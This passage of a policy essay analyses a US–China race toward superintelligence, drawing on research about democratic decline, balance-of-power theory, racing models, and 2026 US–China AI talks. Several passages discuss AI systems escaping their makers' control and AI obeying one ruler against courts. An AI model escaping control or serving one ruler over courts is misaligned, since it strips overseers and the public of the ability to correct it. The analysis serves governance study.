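The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the question of whose values should win is a distraction. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he argued that Amodei's coalition strategy is contrary to American national security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He expects a race to produce superintelligence before anyone has learned to control it, in which case both countries lose, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark has since described a camp that believes superintelligence is inevitable and concludes that its own company or country should build it first.

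Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, says Amodei contradicts himself in a related way, by warning that AI might escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This criticism is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes also warns that Chinese projects would risk misalignment. Bauschard makes a stronger point by asking what it would mean to win. China might lead in robots and factories while the United States led in models, and either lead might disappear with the next release.

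A race can also damage the institutions that the democratic case relies on. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others into how American companies have used the threat of China. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

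Facial recognition illustrates the problem. A democracy that gives up limits on surveillance to stay ahead of a surveillance state has lost part of what it was trying to protect. Still, Transformer accepts that some people who promote the race sincerely fear China, and a warning can be true even when a company profits from it.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this criticism to the most influential of these warnings. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied how governments handled threats to human survival in the 20th century. Sears argued that governments failed to remove those threats because leaders came to see them as dangers to the nation, which called for military strength, instead of dangers to humanity, which called for cooperation. According to the essay, Aschenbrenner's account of the race helps create the dangerous world he describes.

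Aschenbrenner makes a serious argument that the alternative isn't available. He calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He would negotiate after the United States had clearly won. Tegmark's side needs an agreement before that point, when each country still has something to gain by cheating.

Amodei has moved some way towards an early agreement. In November 2026 he called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. President Trump was less interested in slowing down. Kumari reports that he said in September, "Whoever wins AI wins".

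### How often governments change, and how

All these arguments assume something about how well today's political systems predict tomorrow's. Political scientists have measured this for the past century or so.

Wealth may protect democracies less than older evidence suggested. In *Modernization*, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055 in 1985 dollars. Their data ended in 1990. In its 2020 report, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, concluded that Hungary was no longer a democracy, though it was by then much richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

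V-Dem's 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. It found 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic. These counts depend on expert ratings and on where researchers draw the line between democracy and autocracy, but the shift toward autocracy is fairly clear.

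Once a democracy starts to decline, it usually breaks down. In *How Democracies Prevail*, Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) found 59 periods of substantial decline in democracies since 1993, of which 36 had already ended in breakdown. Only about one in five declining democracies since 1900 had avoided breakdown.

Many countries that become more autocratic later recover. Marina Nord and colleagues (2025) found in *When Autocratization Is Reversed* that 52% of all periods of growing autocracy since 1900 soon turned back towards democracy, and 73% of those in the last 30 years. About 90% of these reversals restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

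These two results don't conflict, and together they weaken the claim that democracies would correct themselves after superintelligence. Much of the recorded correction happened after a would-be autocrat had already taken over. If an autocrat had a decisive AI system during the few years before that correction, democracy might never recover.

Autocracies are hard to reform, and a change of leader often doesn't end them. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) found that from 1946 to 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. China's Communist Party has now ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet party, which lasted 74, or Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which held the presidency for 71.

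Today's governments are a fairly good guide to the type of government that will be in charge if superintelligence arrives within five years, but a poor one if it takes 50. In 1976, Spain had only just begun to move away from dictatorship, and South Korea and Taiwan were still dictatorships.

### Whether self-correction would survive superintelligence

The historical rates come from a world in which rulers needed other people. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns do better partly because they attract more people and are more likely to win over soldiers and police, but they couldn't win over machines that reliably follow the ruler's orders.

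Amodei argues that democracy also ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. Governments collect taxes from workers, and workers can strike. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could ignore its citizens without becoming poorer, even without a coup. Americans and Chinese people would both lose this leverage, but the loss would be greater for Americans because their votes currently change governments.

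A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a one-party state that reached superintelligence first would have a 10% chance of staying open to political change. If countries proceed cautiously, a democracy has a 50% chance of reaching it first, and there is a 20% chance that nobody controls the AI. If the democracies race, those chances rise to 80% and 30%. The table shows the overall chance of a future that people can still change.

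| Chance that a democracy which arrived first would stay open to change | If countries proceed cautiously | If democracies race |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 35% |
| 20% | 12% | 13% |
| 10% | 8% | 7% |

In the first row, for example, racing gives 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.35 and is clearly worthwhile. In the second row it makes almost no difference, and in the third, where a democracy is no better at staying open than a one-party state, it does harm. The value of a democratic lead therefore depends on limits on power at home, which gives anyone who believes in such a lead a strong reason to care about those limits.

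It is also unclear what "staying open" would require. A democracy could make its elections permanent and still leave each new majority free to change taxes, laws and the AI's instructions. Its voters would lose little except the option of abolishing elections. But if they could choose a president and couldn't change the values the AI enforced, those values would be permanent even though elections continued.

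For people outside the country, even the first kind would be foreign rule if the country used its AI to decide their affairs. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei proposes to give them a vote. Amodei's coalition would at least let their governments choose whether to join, though he wants the disadvantages of staying out to be clear.

### A president who controls the system alone

Suppose that in 2029 an American president has an AI system that runs the army, the federal police and weapons research, and obeys only him. Congress still meets and newspapers still criticise him. A judge orders the government to stop reading journalists' messages, but the president tells the system to continue, and the judge has no one to enforce the order.

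This is hardly better than a dictatorship by Aschenbrenner's own standard. He values democracy because it corrects mistakes, and here correction depends on one man's willingness to accept it. Yet Aschenbrenner's plan could lead to something similar. He expects the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence in a national project, and he trusts the government's existing checks and balances more than a private company's. Such a project would sit within the executive branch, where the president has the most authority and other people know the least about what is happening.

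The president might still give up control of the system when his term ended. American presidents have a long habit of leaving office, which is a real advantage over a country without such a habit. But his successor would inherit the same unchecked power. If each president had a 95% chance of handing it over, the chance that the first ten all did so would be about 60%.

A democracy would need to limit control of the system before it exists. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation, that judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch, and that the government should never use such weapons against Americans. He would also give anyone facing government action the right to an AI as capable as the government's. A judge's off switch works only if the president can't remove it, so the people who maintain the system shouldn't control the switch.

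### A one-party state that liberalises

Taiwan shows why a country's present government may be a poor guide to its eventual values. The Kuomintang, the nationalist party that had retreated from mainland China, ruled under martial law for 38 years. It lifted martial law in 1987, held and won the first direct presidential election in 1996, then lost the presidency in 2000 and handed over power. Locking in Taiwan's political system in 1975 would have made its dictatorship permanent and prevented the democracy that existed by 2000.

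Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *From Development to Democracy* (2022) that ruling parties such as the Kuomintang gave up their monopoly on power while they were strong, because they expected to keep winning elections. This gives some hope that a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence would also liberalize. Its leaders would have less to fear from opponents than any government in history, so they could safely allow elections, or at least a free press.

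But Slater and Wong also argue that such parties concede when they see signs that their strength has begun to fade. Taiwan's leaders faced an illegal new opposition party, protests at home and pressure from the United States, on which they depended for weapons. A party with loyal AI police and a decisive military advantage would face no comparable pressures, so its leaders could still choose to liberalise but would no longer have the usual reasons to.

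The design of the AI would matter too. An AI trained to uphold Party doctrine might resist the reform. One that obeyed only the general secretary could let a reformist leader carry it out quickly, but his successor could reverse it just as quickly. To make the reform last, the Party would have to put the AI under the control of courts, rival parties or some other body independent of the Party. The American president in 2029 would have to give up control in the same way.

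## Rival national AI systems as a protection for political diversity

If an American president and a Chinese general secretary each made their own rule permanent, at least neither would rule everyone. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many independent states, even at the risk of war, to one power that absorbed the rest, because he expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism". He thought differences of language and religion would keep states apart and competition would hold them in balance.

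Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. No single set of political values should govern the whole world.
2. Several AI powers of comparable strength would stop any one of them from imposing its values on the others.
3. That balance would last.

The first premise is easy to accept for matters on which thoughtful people disagree. But few people want diversity on whether to allow slavery, so almost everyone would make some values universal. The other two premises are predictions. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, found the idea of balancing many AIs against one another interesting. However, his years of trying to stop any one group from dominating Ethereum made him suspect that such a balance is inherently unstable.

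### Diversity between states and freedom inside them

If the balance holds and two blocs each use loyal AI to make their political order permanent at home, the world will have pluralism between states but not within them, because nobody in either bloc will be able to change the order they live under. A socialist in one bloc and a liberal in the other might take some comfort from knowing that their ideas survive abroad, but neither could act on them.

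Diversity between states has also helped people inside them. After the Inquisition banned Galileo from publishing, a Dutch printer published his last major book in Leiden in 1638. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that the threat of leaving can give people more influence at home, but that leaving can also weaken reform by removing the people most likely to demand it.

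All of this depended on people and books being able to cross borders. A government with AI guards and censors could close its border far more thoroughly than East Germany did. If two rival blocs both did this, the division would still protect each government from the other, but it would not protect people from their own government.

Competition might not stop either bloc's values from becoming fixed. Forethought suggests that the world's values could stabilise without much effort from anyone if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well. Under those conditions, a bloc with bad values would be as strong as one with good values, so its rivals' success would put no pressure on it to reform.

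### Whether the balance would last

William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues tested the idea that international systems tend towards a balance of power in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). They studied eight systems that together covered more than 2,000 years, and their findings contradicted it. In ancient China, for example, several strong states fought for centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered its last rival in 221 BC. Modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Napoleon and Hitler, is the standard example of a balance that worked, but it may be an exception.

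Nuclear weapons make conquest much harder than it was for Qin. But a rival could still fall behind if growth accelerated and the leader kept its technology from spreading, or if sabotage failed to slow the leader. The number of rivals would also tend to shrink, because conquered states seldom return and a dominant bloc could stop new rivals from forming.

Rivals might also merge to avoid fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to it. Suppose two equal blocs each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 40% of the original total from war and 50% from an equal split. Splitting territory would preserve both political orders, but a joint government with a compromise constitution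 would replace them both, and people whose views neither bloc shared would have no say in the compromise.

A treaty enforced by AI could preserve the balance, but it could also be a form of lock-in. Even a treaty meant only to keep the world's powers from attacking one another could create the kind of lasting institution that Forethought describes, backed by most of those powers.

Much would depend on the treaty's rules for newcomers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967. A similar cut-off for superintelligence would permanently favour whichever governments happened to qualify. The signatories could reduce this danger by including a procedure for amending the treaty and admitting new members, provided the AI enforced that procedure along with the rest of the treaty.

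Diversity could also become permanent. One of Forethought's examples of lock-in is a future in which independent groups settle space in different directions until they can no longer coordinate. No single ideology could then govern all of them, but no one could stop a cruel group, and each group could still make its own values permanent within its own territory.

### What a race does to safety

While the rivals are still competing, each has a reason to take risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

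A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can win by choosing a level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. If the rival instead lets the leader win, it can expect only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it chooses the lower safety level and wins. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4. The rival then gains nothing by lowering its safety enough to win, because it can expect no more than 0.2 whether it wins or lets the leader win.

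In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster is 60%.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The danger increases as rivals get closer in capability. This is a serious problem for the balance-of-power argument, which depends on rivals of comparable strength. Adding rivals increases the danger further, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

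The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome, and anyone who believes in the balance of power would reject that assumption. If governments trusted the balance, they would fear coming second less, and enmity in the model would be lower. But they don't seem to trust it. In November 2026 Trump repeated that whoever wins at AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

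Rivals could agree to slow down, as the usual reply suggests, but the agreement would need inspections. In the first example, suppose both teams agree on full safety. The leader still wins, because both scores fall to reflect the same level of safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 1, and the rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But the rival could secretly lower its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8.

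In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden AI training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records that let inspectors check how each snapshot was produced, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. This could catch a large training run, but it would be less effective against one that used a better algorithm and needed few chips.

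Inspectors would also have to be careful about what they revealed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. If two governments learned how close their capabilities were without agreeing on limits, they might race harder.

An agreement of this kind also requires the weaker side to accept that it will probably lose. After China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks in November, Global Times called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's nuclear arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries. Chinese officials could make the same objection to a freeze on AI while the United States leads.

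### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, but not about whose values it should have. On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York.

Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to make the dialogue regular and to open a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't specify what would count as an incident. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

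If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack, and an incident channel between the two governments could provide one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

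China and the United States disagree about how far the talks should go. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a preview of the November agenda by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The preview calls for shared definitions of serious risk, reporting rules with consequences for breaking them, and a voice for more countries. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

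The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, and they would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. For example, an officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but has little time to consider it.

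In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, as part of their trade talks.

These talks could make accidents less likely in a race, but they don't slow it down. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump, who is 80, and Xi, who is 73. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem as long as the two of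 them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Rivals beyond the two leaders

The argument would be stronger if there were five or six rival powers, because a balance between two can end with a single defeat. Trump describes the United States and China as the only leading players, and the distribution of hardware mostly supports him. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their worldwide sample and China had about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's AI hardware.

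Other countries may find it hard to catch up. Global Times reports that Trump said his administration would not let American companies build data centres overseas. If he does this, countries that had hoped to host American hardware would have to buy their own chips, build on Chinese technology or do without.

Few governments have written political values into binding rules for AI, but many want models that reflect their own culture. The table separates laws and decrees from advice and state programmes.

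| Place | Law or decree | Advice, plans and programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | An AI law in force since March 2026 includes respect for Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural values among its principles | Support for Vietnamese-language models |
| Russia | A 2022 presidential decree makes protecting "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" state policy, but it isn't specific to AI | A national AI strategy, updated in 2024, that promotes domestic models |
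| India | General laws on online content | A government mission that funds Indian models, and voluntary guidelines on AI |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | General laws against online insults to religion or the state | State-backed Arabic models |
| European Union | The AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires developers of the most powerful general models to reduce risks to fundamental rights | Public funding for open models in European languages |

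Vietnam's law is the closest of these to China's Article 4, but it states a general principle, which is much weaker than China's question bank with pass marks. Russia's official complaint resembles the American one about "woke" AI. President Vladimir Putin said in November 2023 that some Western models were biased and ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture.

India's policy was briefly stricter than it is now. In February 2024, a minister said that Google's Gemini had broken the law with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March, the IT ministry advised companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested models to the public. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after start-ups objected.

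The Gulf states rely more on owning AI developers than on AI rules. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, launched an Arabic chatbot in 2025 and advertised the chatbot's knowledge of Islamic culture and values. A government that owns the developer can influence a model without publishing any requirement, so the absence of a law is weak evidence that the government has no influence.

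The European Union regulates what AI does to people more than what it says about politics. A chatbot could criticise the EU in every answer and still comply with the AI Act. But the act does favour some values, because it protects fundamental rights, which are a political commitment that many Europeans would be glad to make permanent.

None of these places is close to having a leading system of its own. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, while the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware. These programmes may preserve languages and local knowledge in AI, which is worth doing, but they wouldn't let a country resist a superintelligence.

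### What open-weight models carry

Countries without much hardware can adapt open-weight models instead. A university in Hanoi or Nairobi can download one, retrain it on local texts and run it without anyone's permission. The original developer can't recall the copies, so a government that later bans a view can't easily remove it from models already in use abroad.

But the copies tend to come from a few places. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with just under 16% for American ones. AI Singapore, a national programme, built a 2025 version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. K2 Think, a reasoning model that institutions in the United Arab Emirates released the same year, also began as a Qwen model. A user who compares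 the Singaporean and Emirati models may see two national projects, but both derive from models made by a company that must follow Chinese rules.

Retraining Qwen can weaken its pro-China lean but doesn't reliably remove it. A developer in Singapore will presumably check the model's answers about the South China Sea carefully, but may not think to check how it describes strikes, courts or religious minorities.

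For everyday use, open-weight models probably add more diversity than they remove, because the alternative for most countries is to rent a closed model from an American company. They do less to preserve a balance of power. A country still needs chips to run many copies, and a government that believed a model gave it a decisive advantage probably wouldn't let anyone publish it.

### When national rules collide

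A company that sells one model everywhere may get into trouble with one government by obeying another. For example, MeriTalk reports that the General Services Administration's new clause requires contractors to disclose changes made for foreign governments, and that many of its requirements also apply to subcontractors.

Suppose a French developer adjusts its model to satisfy the AI Act, and an American contractor uses it to build a translation service for a federal agency. The contractor has to investigate the model's history and disclose the adjustment, even if it only made the model less likely to discriminate. The agency may still buy the service, but an official who sees "modified for a foreign government" on one bid and no such disclosure on another may prefer the second because nobody will have to defend it to Congress.

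A Chinese developer faces a greater conflict because it must train the political requirement into the model instead of relying on a removable filter. To sell the model in Washington, it would have to disclose that training or maintain a separate version without it.

Small companies often can't afford to make several national versions of a model, as large ones can, so conflicting rules could increase the variety of answers between countries while reducing the number of suppliers within each. Such rules could also discourage small countries from setting their own requirements, because a company may leave a market of five million people rather than make a change that might lose it a federal contract.

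### Whether models from different countries hold different values

Rival systems can protect diversity only if they differ, and they do differ in how they describe political figures. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* had models from several regions describe thousands of well-known people, then measured how favourable each description was. Favourability varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt, and American models also differed from one another.

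Ozerov's results divide less clearly by country. On the main chart, the models from South Korea, France, Canada and Germany rank 7th, 15th, 17th and 20th out of 25, with American or Chinese models between them. Models from rival countries also have in common that they adapt their answers to the language of the question. Answers even differed slightly between the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional characters used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

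Outside sensitive political topics, different models' answers can be very similar. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many models open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the responses were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. This measures originality more than values, but it suggests that models trained by different companies can end up giving much the same answers.

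Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for values more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly had models choose between two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives or receiving a sum of money, and inferred a scale of preferences from the choices. The more capable the models were, the more similar their preferences were to one another. If that trend continued, rival superintelligences might agree on many things that their governments never thought to regulate.

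Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticized the method in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), showing that small changes in how a survey presents its options can alter the cultural values a model appears to hold.

These studies suggest that models from different countries differ most on the subjects their governments care about and much less on others. A balance between American and Chinese systems would preserve two accounts of Taiwan, but it would do less to protect the many ways of life that neither government has tried to put into a model.

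### One project, or one system that protects disagreement

Because racing is dangerous and a balance between rivals may not last, some people would rather replace the rivalry. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose that countries build advanced AI in a single secure institution that they govern together and forbid it everywhere else, which would end the race by leaving only one developer.

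The members of a joint AI project would still have to decide who controls it. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, offers a partial precedent. The United States began with about 61% of the votes but needed support from some of its partners for important decisions. A country that expects to win an AI race might accept similar terms, and one that expects to come second might prefer them to losing.

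The more worrying precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was in place, and the Soviet Union refused. Kratsios's rejection of global governance suggests that the current American government wouldn't make even that offer for AI.

One failure also matters more when there is only a single project, though rivalry doesn't always reduce the risk. Suppose any given system has a 20% chance of escaping its makers' control. With two independent systems, the chance that at least one escapes is 36%, and the chance that both do is 4%. Two systems are therefore safer than one if a system still under control could contain an escaped one, and more dangerous if it couldn't. If similar training gave both systems the same flaw, they would fail together,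 and having two would give no protection.

Another possibility is a single powerful system with the narrow purpose of letting people go on disagreeing. The philosopher Robert Nozick described the political version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his "framework for utopia", people form communities with whatever rules they like, and anyone may leave. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the writer Scott Alexander added a central government that would stop communities from conquering one another, protect the right to leave and make sure children learn about life elsewhere.

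An AI could enforce such a framework. Unlike two locked blocs, the framework would protect people from their own community's rulers as well as from foreign ones. The AI could preserve the right to leave, just as it might preserve elections.

The framework isn't neutral, though. A strict religious community might regard lessons about other ways of life as an attack on its faith, and the Chinese Communist Party would object to a power that let whole provinces leave. Someone would also have to build the system before any rival gained a decisive advantage, and convince the rest of the world that the system had no hidden loyalty to its makers. A right to leave doesn't help someone no other community will accept, so the system might have to make some communities take in people they didn't want.
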